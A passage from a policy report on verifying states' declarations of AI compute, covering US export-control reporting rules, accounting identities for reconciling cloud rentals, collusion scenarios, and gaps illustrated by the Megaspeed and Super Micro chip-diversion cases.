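The company that owned the chips would have to apply, as the US Census Bureau also told exporters in *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*. If it could not vouch for everything itself, it would have to name the other companies involved, such as the building's owner or security firm. This would have helped with cases like Oracle's cluster in Johor, where the owner of the chips, the user and possibly the landlord are different companies.

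Applicants would also have had to meet further certification and vetting requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* requires a credible plan for, or track record of, meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards at large data centers and complying with US export law. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a copy from August 2026, also requires a plan for, or record of, respecting human rights. Some of the security duties would have started only in January 2026, according to JD Supra.

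The caps would have been more useful than the certificates for checking declarations. To enforce the caps, BIS would have needed running totals of the TPP shipped to each capped country and each national VEU. These totals would have been close to a register of AI compute by location for most of the world, although the seller's government would have kept them and they would not have shown who rented the chips.

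BIS never enforced the rule. It told its officials not to on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The law firm's later analysis mentions protests from industry and from US partners and allies. BIS formally rescinded the rule on November 19, 2026, in the same document that restricted large rentals to Chinese companies.

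The rescission's effect on the original program of October 2024 is less clear. Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter article *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, writes that BIS removed the data center framework from the regulations, but elsewhere mentions only the removal of its caps. Both readings are plausible because the AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten the section that created the program. Deleting the additions could have restored the 2024 version or left no provision for data centers. Morrison Foerster says only that BIS removed "most" of the AI Diffusion Rule.

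If the program survived, more data centers may now want to join. Indosat, for example, has needed a license for new chips since November, and advance approval would spare its suppliers from applying for a license for each order.

### Conditions on H200 sales to China

US reporting conditions also apply in China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses to export H200-class chips to China and began judging applications case by case. The H200 is an Nvidia chip with the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

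The exporter has to get a description of the know-your-customer (KYC) procedures of the Chinese company receiving the chips and pass it on to BIS. These procedures are meant to keep military users and blacklisted companies from logging in remotely. If the recipient plans to rent out the chips, the exporter also has to give BIS a list of the intended remote users that are located in China or seven other countries, including Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. The recipient is not allowed to pass the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

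This is one of the few US rules that require the names of cloud customers and include a test based on the ultimate parent, but it has large gaps as a rental record. The list contains *intended* users, and the exporter does not have to say how many chips each will get or update the list on a schedule. The list also leaves out customers from most countries. For example, a Brazilian company that rented 5,000 H200s in Shanghai would not have to be listed, although someone checking Brazil's declaration would want to know about the rental.

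The rule produces better information about the chips themselves. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test a sample from every shipment, so BIS would have a measured TPP as well as the manufacturer's figure. The exporter also has to report how many of the same chips it has sold to US customers, because China may receive no more than half as much computing power as those customers. If China declared the H200s on its territory, the US government could compare the declared number with its license files. Unlike the VEU program, this rule gives the US government no right to inspect the chips after they arrive.

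BIS kept its presumption of denial for sales to Chinese companies' sites outside China. A Chinese company could therefore get a license to install H200s in Shanghai but would probably be denied one for Johor, Malaysia.

### The Gulf approvals

The large, publicly announced approvals that carry reporting duties are in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Both countries need US licenses for advanced chips, and the November 2026 rule did not change that.

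Microsoft disclosed the first large numbers in November 2025. It said that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the Emirates under the Biden administration, and that the Commerce Department had licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 in September 2025. If Microsoft converted by TPP, the total of 81,900 A100s is about 26,000 H100-equivalents.

Later that month, the Commerce Department approved sales to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. That is about 133,000 H100-equivalents per company based on a TPP of 60,000 per chip, or about 88,000 based on the GB300's speed with 16-bit numbers.

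G42 is also building a campus in Abu Dhabi that includes Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. When the US and Emirati governments announced the campus in May 2025, they said they would jointly regulate access to its compute and reserve it for American hyperscalers and other approved cloud providers. They did not say at the time how many chips the United States would license for the cluster or what either government would learn about the cluster's customers.

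The Commerce Department said that G42 and Humain had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that BIS would monitor compliance, but it did not publish a reporting schedule, a list of required facts or a rule on whether US officials may enter the buildings. Microsoft referred to strict safeguards for its own chips in similarly general terms. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the two companies announced a binding agreement with assurances to both governments but did not release the text.

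Companies have commercial reasons for this secrecy, and US law also protects it. The Export Control Reform Act bars the government from publishing license applications, licenses and the reports that companies file under them, unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that publication is in the national interest. Congressional committees can still ask for them.

### What the reports could prove about a declaration

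The arrangements differ most in how often someone has to report:

| Arrangement | Who reports | Which facts | How often | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center VEU program | The data center and reexporters | Chips, deliveries, customers and their use | Twice a year | No known approvals, current status unclear |
| AI Diffusion Rule | The owner of the chips | Security, other companies involved, and the facts needed to apply TPP limits | At application and afterwards | Never enforced, rescinded |
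| H200 exports to China | The exporter, with information from the recipient | Chips, KYC procedures, intended remote users | With each application | Took effect in January 2026 |
| Gulf licenses | The licensed companies | Not public | Not public | Approved by November 2025 |

Even reporting twice a year is slow for rentals that can begin and end within a quarter. Reports under the November 2026 rule are monthly, but they probably cover only chips, not cloud customers. The first monthly cycle starts on December 1, according to Gayed.

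The reports would be most useful for checking a host state's count of the chips in its territory. If the Emirates declared 60,000 H100-equivalents but the approved data centers there had reported 150,000 to BIS, the US government would know that the declaration was wrong, or at least that the two figures used different definitions. The companies would have had good reason to report honestly, because they want to keep buying American chips.

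A customer state's declaration is harder to check this way. Only the VEU program would regularly link customers to the compute they use, and only for data centers that joined it. Tencent's provider, for example, is in Japan, where American chips have not needed this kind of approval.

Other governments would have even less information. India could not see what G42 reports about an Indian customer, and China could not see what Humain reports about a Chinese one. The Secretary of Commerce could release figures in the national interest, but the United States could then publish reports that embarrass its rivals while withholding similar ones about its friends. A third state would have good reason to distrust figures chosen this way, even if each was accurate.

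### The host state's objection

A host government can object that this system is one-sided. The United States learns which companies use a data center in Abu Dhabi, how its network is built and who guards it. The Emirates gets no such report about a data center in Virginia, even if Emirati companies rent chips there. The information could be useful for more than export controls, since a list of customers and a description of security measures would interest any intelligence agency.

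The usual reply is that the host state accepted these terms in exchange for the chips. That is fair for the VEU program, which is voluntary and depends on assurances from the host government. The host can also get much of the same information from the data center, because it has legal power over companies on its territory. The United States has an interest in knowing whether chips it agreed to sell have ended up with someone else.

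But governments can't easily refuse the terms, because American companies design most of the best chips. A government that refuses may have to do without a large AI industry or buy weaker chips elsewhere. Gayed argues that the AI Diffusion Rule drove allied governments to negotiate with suppliers outside the United States. If so, very intrusive terms could reduce what the United States learns, because the operator of a data center full of Chinese chips has no reason to report to BIS.

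The reply also does not cover the data center's customers. If a French company rents chips in Abu Dhabi, the US government could get the company's name, even though neither the company nor the French government took part in the deal. The VEU application partly allows for this, because a data center may leave out its customer list if a law forbids disclosure. A host state could pass such a law to protect foreign customers, but BIS could then refuse to approve the data center.

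A report used to check declarations could contain much less, since the floor plan and staff rules would not be needed. The host state could receive the same report on the same day, so that it could at least correct mistakes before the United States used the figures against it.

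## How would state inventories, rental records and customer-state declarations be compared?

Comparing the records mostly means adding up chips. The number of chips in a host state should equal the number their owners use plus the number they rent out, and any chips that a provider rents to a foreign company should also appear in the declaration by that company's government. But the figures can easily differ even when every report is honest, and they can still match when some reports are false.

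### What published frameworks propose

Baker and colleagues propose the most detailed framework for declarations. Any organization that owns or uses large amounts of AI compute, including a cloud provider, would declare both what it owns and what it uses. The framework adapts a test from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. A declaration must be correct, meaning everything in it is true, and complete, meaning it leaves nothing out.

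A state could run undeclared jobs in a data center that inspectors know about. To catch this, Baker and colleagues propose devices that record the data passing between chips or the power the chips draw, so that inspectors can check whether the declared jobs account for nearly all the computing. A state could also leave an entire data center undeclared. Inspectors would look for such data centers by tracking random samples of chips from the factory until their destruction, checking who owns each chip and where it is.

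Scher and Thiergart also start with a registry of chips, their owners and their locations. They advise inspectors to track chips instead of searching for secret data centers, because a site with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts, so a site that small would be hard to pick out. The chips come from fewer than 20 factories.

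Neither framework compares a provider's list of customers with what the customers' governments declare. Baker and colleagues come closest when they ask how to tell whether a provider or its customer is to blame for a violation. They expect the provider or the host government to notice a violation before international inspectors do, so failure to report it could suggest complicity. Scher and Thiergart call know-your-customer rules a step toward a registry of chip use but think such rules are unlikely to work between states, since one government could be behind many apparent customers.

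Both frameworks are designed for a very determined opponent. Scher and Thiergart consider a government that might spend billions of dollars to evade verification. Baker and colleagues consider a case in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users all work together to deceive inspectors. Rental records would be useless in that case, but a provider from a rival state would usually have little reason to join such a plot. Comparing records is also much cheaper than attaching sensors to millions of chips. It would fit Baker and colleagues' category of "supplementary" methods, which a cheat can get around only by taking steps that other methods might detect.

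Rental records could also help with a weakness in the simplest kind of agreement, a cap on how much compute each state's companies own. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors could verify such a cap with declarations of ownership and a search for hidden clusters, without asking how anyone uses the chips. But a state at its cap could still rent another 50,000 chips abroad. Baker and colleagues recognize that a host outside the agreement could rent chips to a member, and suggest persuading hosts to join or using export controls to keep chips in cooperative states. Rental records would show how much a member was renting from the hosts that did join.

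### The accounting identities

An accounting identity is an equation that is true by definition. If the reported figures don't satisfy it, at least one of them is wrong or the reporters have used different definitions. For a host state, the identity is:

capacity in the host state = own use + domestic rental + rental to each foreign state

"Own use" covers the chips that local owners keep for themselves, including idle ones. "Domestic rental" covers chips that local companies rent. Some foreign companies own and use chips in the host state, and the simplest solution is to treat these chips as rentals too. For example, if ByteDance owned a cluster in Malaysia, Malaysia would list it as a rental under China.

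The identity for a customer state is:

compute available to the state = domestic stock − what it rents out to foreigners + what it rents abroad

Let K be the capacity on a state's territory, U own use, D domestic rental, A the compute available to the state's companies, and R(h, b) the compute in state h that companies from state b rent. The two identities are then:

K(h) = U(h) + D(h) + Σ R(h, b), summed over all foreign customer states b

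A(b) = K(b) − Σ R(b, c) + Σ R(h, b), summed over all foreign customers c and all foreign hosts h

Each cross-border rental is subtracted from the host state's total and added to the customer state's. Summing the second identity over all states therefore cancels the rentals, so the compute available to all states equals the capacity of all data centers. This is a weak test by itself because opposite errors also cancel. One state could leave out 10,000 chips while another mistakenly reported 10,000 too many. Comparing each R separately is a better test. For 20 states, this means 20 × 19 = 380 possible figures, though most would be small or zero.

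If a host state reports 90,000 chips under own use, no other government has a figure to compare with it. The same is true of domestic rental. A provider that wanted to hide a foreign rental would therefore do best to report the chips as own use.

### Counting the stock

The host's identity only divides up a total, so someone has to check the total separately. A second equation helps:

stock at the end of the quarter = stock at the start + arrivals − departures − scrapped chips

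Chip makers and distributors have sales records for the arrivals. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors check samples of these records from the past few years. They expect even secret government projects to have bought their chips through channels that investigators could trace. Sales records are less useful for the other terms. Avellar and Grunewald point out that US export files add up past shipments but don't show what is in a building today, so the data center also has to keep an inventory.

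Small differences between the records are normal because operators replace failed chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that operators replace about nine of every 2,000 advanced chips a year because of hardware and memory failures, or about 900 in a state with 200,000. A registry that gave every chip an identity number and tracked it from factory to destruction would make these replacements easier to trace. Ansari compares such a registry to the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of uranium and plutonium.

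Inspectors could check the inventory by picking serial numbers at random and asking to see the chips. If an operator had secretly moved 5% of its listed chips, the chance that a random sample of 100 would include none of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Inspectors would also have to check that the chips were real. In a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, US prosecutors allege that smugglers replaced servers with dummies carrying copied serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection.

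A sample drawn from the inventory can reveal listed chips that are missing, but not chips that were never listed. To find those, inspectors would have to start from the sales records or from racks in the building and look for the chips in the inventory.

### An invented example

Suppose state C declares 200,000 H100-equivalents on its territory for one quarter. Local owners use 90,000, other local companies rent 30,000, and foreign companies rent 80,000. According to the providers' records, companies from state B rent 50,000 of those 80,000. State B declares only 20,000, which leaves a gap of 30,000.

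Half of the gap, 15,000, comes from a contract that a company from B signed through a subsidiary in state D. The provider traced the subsidiary to its ultimate parent, but B's government asked only companies on its own territory about their contracts. The other states can test this explanation. If D's government counted the subsidiary as a local company, D's declaration should be 15,000 higher than the providers' figure for D.

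Another 5,000 comes from counting differently. One customer rented 10,000 H100-equivalents for the first half of the quarter, and they were idle afterward. The provider reported the peak, 10,000, while B reported the quarter's average, 5,000.

A further 4,000 comes from chips that a company from B rented and then sublet to a company from state E. The provider still listed them under B, but B didn't declare them because its company wasn't using them. E should have declared them.

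The reconciliation adjusts both sides:

| Step | Providers' records for B | B's declaration | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 50,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Add the subsidiary's contract to B's figure | 50,000 | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Replace the peak with the average | 45,000 | 35,000 | 10,000 |
| Move the sublet chips to E | 41,000 | 35,000 | 6,000 |

B had failed to declare 15,000 H100-equivalents, and the providers had listed 9,000 too many under B. Neither error was necessarily a lie. The remaining 6,000 could be a rental that B is hiding, a customer that a provider has wrongly linked to B, or an ordinary mistake by either side.

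The importance of the 6,000 difference depends on the purpose of the agreement. If B has 300,000 H100-equivalents at home and rents none of them to foreigners, its total under the identity is 335,000 using its own corrected figure and 341,000 using the providers' figure. That difference of less than 2% hardly matters for an estimate of national capacity. But 6,000 H100s running for 90 days at 35% utilization could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so the difference could not be ignored under an agreement that limited large training runs.

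### Rules for a working scheme

Most of the original gap arose because the states had not settled a few definitions in advance. If they had, they could have spent their time on the 6,000.

The inventories, rental records and declarations would need common units, because a GB300 counts for about 3.8 H100s by TPP but only about 2.5 by its speed with 16-bit numbers. If B and the provider had used different conversions for about 4,700 GB300s, that alone would have created a gap of about 6,000 H100-equivalents. It would be safer for everyone to report how many chips of each model they have recorded and for one office to convert all the counts with the same published table.

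**Dates** matter just as much. Each report should cover the same quarter and list when each rental started and ended. The main figure should be an average:

average chips rented = chip-hours in the quarter ÷ hours in the quarter

Averages have the advantage of always adding up to the stock. If one customer has 10,000 chips for the first half of the quarter and another has the same chips for the second half, their averages are 5,000 each and add up to 10,000. Their peaks add up to 20,000, twice as many chips as exist. The peak is still worth reporting separately because it shows the largest cluster a company had at one time.

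A **reporting threshold** keeps small customers out of the system but creates discrepancies. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 chips. If a provider counts 1,020 for one customer and reports them, while the customer's government counts 990 and reports nothing, the records differ by 1,020 chips instead of 30. Providers and governments could prevent this by adding one line with the total for all rentals below the threshold, without naming the customers. The host's figures would then still add up to its full stock.

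The threshold also has to account for time. Over a 90-day quarter, a company that rents 10,000 chips for nine days has the same average as one that rents 1,000 throughout, although its cluster is ten times as large. It would be better to require a report if either the average or the peak is high. Baker and colleagues add that a state could combine two small violations, one in a declared data center and one in a hidden cluster, so they suggest setting each threshold at half the amount that would cause concern. Avellar and Grunewald recommend reviewing thresholds regularly or tying them to something like annual chip production, so that they don't apply to more and more customers as compute gets cheaper.

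The states also need a single rule of attribution, because the identities work only if each chip belongs to exactly one customer state. The rule could assign rented chips to the state where the ultimate parent of the last company in the rental chain, which uses the chips, has its headquarters. Banking statisticians have a similar problem with loans to subsidiaries. Any rule would be arbitrary in some cases, such as a joint venture with two equal owners from different states. The states could divide the venture's chips equally or assign them all to the state where it has its head office. For the arithmetic, which option they choose matters less than whether the provider and both governments apply the same one.

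Finally, the parties need a procedure for queries. All of them should submit their figures at the same time. If B could read the providers' records first, it could copy the 50,000 into its declaration, and the match would prove nothing. For the same reason, the first query to B should request a list of its companies' contracts without revealing which contract is missing.

Software could do much of the matching. Avellar and Grunewald describe an online platform for export controls that would compare companies' customer reports with licenses and shipping records. The platform would flag missing reports, duplicates, and reports filed for the wrong building, and officials would review the high-risk cases. A similar system could match rentals by customer, location and date.

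For results that stay ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe steps:

1. Ask for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from the member states, as in past arms control.
2. Investigate the particular company or data center more closely.
3. Use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows.
4. In extreme cases, demand that some or all of the suspected state's AI clusters shut down during the investigation.
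5. Apply part of a penalty, so that a state can't profit from a series of ambiguous violations.

The discrepancy of 6,000 in the example would probably justify the first two steps. Inspectors could start with the provider's contracts and payment records for the customers that B did not declare. Shutting down clusters over a gap of that size would be hard to defend, especially as the provider may have made the error.

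### Which false declarations would show up

Each pair of records is sensitive to different lies:

| Records compared | What a gap could expose | What would still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Host's inventory and chip makers' sales records | A host that leaves out whole clusters | Smuggled chips and chips from makers that don't report |
| Host's inventory and providers' records | A host that declares fewer chips than providers have there, or a provider that can't account for all its chips | Foreign rentals that a provider calls its own use |
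| Providers' records and customer state's declaration | A customer state that leaves out rentals, or a provider that invents them | Rentals missing from both |
| Host's rental figures and customer state's declaration | A customer state that leaves out rentals, if the host gathered its own figures | Rentals missing from both |

The comparison in the last row adds little if the host copies the providers' records, because an error by a provider would then appear in both sources. The comparison would be more useful if the host sent its own inspectors or read the electricity meters.

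The comparison is also better at catching a state that declares too little than one that declares too much. A state that wanted to look stronger than it is could claim to rent 50,000 chips abroad when it rents 20,000. The providers' records would show only 20,000, but the state could say it rents the other 30,000 from providers that do not report.

### What happens if some of the reporters collude

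Suppose B wants to hide a rental of 10,000 chips in C. Whether it succeeds depends on who helps:

| Who takes part | How they hide the rental | Would the comparison reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| B's government alone | It leaves the rental out of its declaration | Yes, because the providers' figure for B is higher |
| B's government and the customer | The customer rents through a shell company that claims to have a parent in D | Only if D's government does not also count the shell company as its own |
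| B's and C's governments | C removes the rental from the figures it passes on | Yes, if the provider also reports directly to someone else |
| B's government and the provider | The provider lists the chips as its own use or as idle | No |
| B's government, the provider and C's government | They leave the chips out of C's inventory as well | No, though sales records might |

The smallest group that can reliably defeat the comparison is the customer's government and the provider. The inventory would still be correct, so inspectors who counted the chips would find nothing wrong. They might notice that supposedly idle chips were drawing a lot of power. Scher and Thiergart propose comparing a data center's expected power use with its actual use to find undeclared chips, and the same readings could help here. But the provider could explain the power use by claiming to be training its own model,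 and inspectors would need much deeper access to disprove that.

Giving a false customer name is riskier for the provider than falsely claiming to use the chips itself. If the provider listed the 10,000 chips under a made-up company from D, D's government would find a rental in the records that it had not declared. This would replace one mismatch with another, unless D also joined B and the provider in the deception.

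Collusion is easiest when one government has power over several of the parties that report. If a cloud provider headquartered in B rents chips in C to another company from B, then B's government can pressure both the provider and the customer. B's government may therefore control the provider's records as well as its own declaration, so other states should give very little weight to a match between the two. They would do better to rely on C's inventory and on inspections there.

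A provider and its home government, A, could also try to embarrass B by falsely recording another company's rental as B's. Inspectors could confirm that the chips exist but not who used them last quarter. B's government could present its companies' invoices and bank statements, which A might call forgeries. The scheme would therefore need evidence from someone outside the dispute, such as the host state or a bank in a third country.

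Secrets are harder to keep when many people know them. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting and rewarding whistleblowers. To show how many people large AI projects involve, they note that OpenAI's GPT-4 paper names 287 contributors, not counting staff at Microsoft, which supplied the computing infrastructure. Changing the label on a rental would take far fewer people, perhaps some managers and a few billing employees. But the engineers who set up the customer's cluster might also know who it was for, and a whistleblower program could reach them too.

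### How much a match or a mismatch proves

B's government can usually find out what its own companies rent and from whom. If it wants to cheat, it can declare every rental from providers that report and leave out the rest, so that its declaration matches the records exactly. But an honest state may have a large mismatch because of subsidiaries, subletting and different dates. Whether a declaration matches the records is therefore only weak evidence of whether the state is honest.

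Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how weak. Suppose other governments start with a 20% suspicion that B is hiding a large rental. The chance that B is cheating, given a match, is:

(0.2 × chance that a cheat's figures match) ÷ (0.2 × chance that a cheat's figures match + 0.8 × chance that an honest state's figures match)

No state has declared its rented compute yet, so nobody knows these chances. The figures below are invented to show how the result depends on them:

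| Situation | Honest states that match | Cheats that match | Suspicion after a match | Suspicion after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No common rules | 40% | 30% | 16% | 23% |
| Common rules | 90% | 30% | 8% | 64% |
| Common rules, and more providers report | 90% | 10% | 3% | 69% |

Without common rules, a match lowers the estimated probability that a state is cheating only from 20% to 16%, and a mismatch raises it only to 23%. Agreeing on units, dates and attribution makes a mismatch much more informative, because honest states then rarely have one. It makes less difference to a match, because a cheating state can still leave out rentals that are missing from the records. Only wider reporting makes that harder. Even in the table's best case, almost a third of the states with a mismatch would be honest.

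Repeated comparisons would also help, because random errors should make an honest state's declaration too high in some quarters and too low in others. If both were equally likely and the errors were independent, the chance of eight declarations in a row being too low would be 1 in 256. But an honest mistake can also repeat. If B's government never asks about foreign subsidiaries, its figure will be too low every time, so the other states should resolve known differences in method before they draw conclusions from the pattern.

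## Which rented compute would the records miss?

Comparing records works only for rentals that a provider records under the right name and reports. The comparison can miss rented compute for four reasons: the record names the wrong party, the customer splits its rentals across many small records, no cooperating provider has a record, or the customer buys something other than the use of chips. Each problem needs a different remedy. For example, an ownership check can correct a wrong name but can't supply a missing record.

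### The record names the wrong party

Ordinary subsidiaries are the easiest to trace. If a Shanghai company rents through its Singapore office, the contract names a Singapore company, but business registries and annual reports usually reveal the parent. Avellar and Grunewald propose that sellers screen high-risk chip buyers with software that searches such filings for links to restricted companies. They warn that the software can miss a well-hidden owner if its data is incomplete or out of date. They also see the screening as a check before a sale, since it can't monitor a customer afterward. A cloud provider would have to repeat the check, because a customer can change owners during a five-year contract.

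A strict ownership percentage would be easy to get around. In September 2025, BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least 50% owned by blacklisted companies, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). It also told exporters to treat a significant minority stake as a warning sign. Providers could do the same when they trace a customer's parent, and ask more questions about a 49% stake.

Shell companies are harder to detect because the registered owner may be a stand-in. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking whether a customer's line of business fits the amount of compute it wants. A small trading firm that rents 20,000 chips would stand out. They rate the check as having low effectiveness because a determined customer can set up or buy a company that plausibly needs the chips.

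When a customer resells or sublets compute, the provider may know that customer but not who uses the chips. The 2024 US proposal would have made foreign resellers identify their customers to the same standard as American providers. That would work best for the first reseller, which the provider can cut off. If that reseller sells to other resellers, the provider depends on companies it has no contract with. A tenant that sublets part of a leased cluster is effectively a reseller, so its lease could impose the same duties.

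Avellar and Grunewald also propose that accredited auditors review whether sellers have checked their customers. They rate these audits as medium. A seller could still avoid scrutiny by failing to flag its large customers. At a cloud provider, auditors could look for missing customers by comparing the customer list with the total number of chips.

A record with the wrong customer name does less damage than a missing record. The chips still appear in the host state's inventory and in the provider's total, so inspectors know which building to visit. If the named customer and the real one are in the same country, the error does not affect the comparison. For example, Yunda Technology was the intermediary that bought Amazon cloud services for Shenzhen University. If Yunda is Chinese, a record listing only Yunda would still show the right customer state.

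### The customer scatters its rentals

A company that wants 10,000 chips could stay below a reporting threshold of 1,000 by renting 999 or fewer from each of 11 providers. Pooled records would let someone add up these rentals.

Pooling records works well if a company uses its own name everywhere, but fails if it rents through 11 shell companies, because nobody knows that their accounts belong together. Pooled records are therefore only as reliable as the ownership checks behind them. The shell companies could even rent from one provider in one building, where their chips could work together much more easily than chips at 11 sites.

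Avellar and Grunewald would limit compute provisioning audits, in which a provider totals each customer's use, to heavy users in places with a high risk of restricted uses. That limit makes sense for export controls, but a company could escape the audit by signing its contracts in a low-risk country. The linked-data-center provision in the November 2026 rule does not prevent this, because it treats unconnected data centers as separate.

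### No cooperating provider has a record

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the most prominent suspected case. It split from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, in 2023 and quickly bought $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips, according to *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, World Trade Scanner's repost of a New York Times investigation. That would buy roughly 64,000 H100s at about $31,000 each. Cherney reported for Reuters that the chips went to Malaysia and Indonesia, where they appeared to serve customers in China remotely.

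US authorities also suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China itself, which would be a different problem for a state declaration than remote use. If Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia, Megaspeed should have the rental records, though it might not report them honestly. Chips diverted to China would count as part of China's domestic stock, and there would be no rental to record.

The suspicion grew partly because, according to Tom's Hardware, US officials noticed that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centers seemed able to hold. This suggests that checking a host state's inventory against sales records could reveal discrepancies. But the mismatch did not show where the chips were or who was using them.

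The US government opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and US agents visited the company with Singaporean police. In November 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred.

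The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed (Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026)), but no charges against the company are publicly known. Singapore's prime minister said police had released the company's former chief executive because they found no basis for prosecution, although the investigation of the company continues (AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026)). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Two years of investigation and an on-site visit have not publicly established where the chips are.

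### Dummy servers and undeclared sites

Chips can also end up at sites that nobody has declared. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China without a license. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Charges Super Micro Insiders for Using Fake Documents and Shell Companies*.

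Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China in about three weeks in the spring of 2025. At the price Indosat paid for its Blackwell racks, that sum would buy about 30,000 H100-equivalents.

The buyer was supposed to be storing the servers in warehouses. When Super Micro's compliance team planned an inspection, the defendants allegedly filled the warehouses with thousands of non-working copies (eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*). The Justice Department said surveillance video showed workers using hair dryers to move labels from real servers to the copies (Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, Reuters).

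One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026)). The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026)). The third man was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Sun's plea is strong evidence of a scheme, but no trial has tested the details.

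If the allegations are true, a host state could in good faith declare servers that had already left the country, and its inventory would still match the sales records. The real chips would be in China, and no foreign provider would have a record of them.

Avellar and Grunewald describe two remedies for this kind of deception and rate both as highly effective. One checks a chip's location by measuring delay. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key that a dummy doesn't have. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the reply within 2 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip can't be more than 200 kilometers away and so can't be in China.

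The check would be fairly cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Researchers have built a simple version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. The Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location verification on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

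An operator could try to fool the check by delaying replies, using unusually fast connections or taking over one of the servers that measure the delay. The Super Micro case also illustrates a simpler weakness, which is that a buyer can explain a missing reply by saying that the server is still switched off in a warehouse.

The other remedy, random return requests, also covers stored chips. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. If a buyer had secretly moved a fifth of its chips, ten requests would include at least one missing chip about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Staff would have to confirm each chip's identity electronically, because someone could move a label from one chip to another.

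Both remedies establish where a chip is but not who uses it. An undeclared customer in Shenzhen could still be using a chip that is where it should be in Johor.

### Clouds that answer to the customer state

Chinese companies also run clouds outside China, which leave a gap in the records' coverage even when they obey every law. The companies that BIS blacklisted along with Megaspeed include Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips.

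Suppose a Chinese cloud company owns 20,000 chips in Malaysia and rents them to a startup in Shanghai. China is then both the customer's state and the provider's home state, so a match between the provider's report and China's declaration would be little evidence that the declaration is accurate. Outside China, only Malaysia's government has direct power over the data center.

Host states could address this by requiring rental records from every data center on their territory, whoever owns it. That would help if the host were willing to enforce the rule against an important investor. Even then, a Malaysian inspector would find it much easier to count the chips than to confirm which Chinese company used them last month.

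US export controls have probably kept this gap fairly small, because a company with a Chinese parent needs a license to buy advanced American chips even for a site abroad. Many Chinese clouds have to rent such chips instead, from owners whose records at least name the Chinese cloud. The gap would grow if Chinese clouds filled foreign data centers with Chinese-made chips.

Government-run clouds are a smaller problem but harder to solve. A government could let an ally's laboratory use 10,000 chips for free, without a contract or an invoice, and declare the use as its own. No private company would have a record to compare with the declaration, and inspectors are unlikely to get into a military data center. As with collusion between a government and a provider, records alone would not reveal the arrangement.

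### Use that is not chip rental

A customer can use a lot of compute without renting any identifiable chip. With platform as a service (PaaS), the customer uploads data and the provider's software trains or adapts a model. With software as a service (SaaS), the customer uses a finished program, for example by paying for an AI model's answers. The provider may bill by the completed job or by the amount of text. A rule that covers only infrastructure as a service would miss both PaaS and SaaS.

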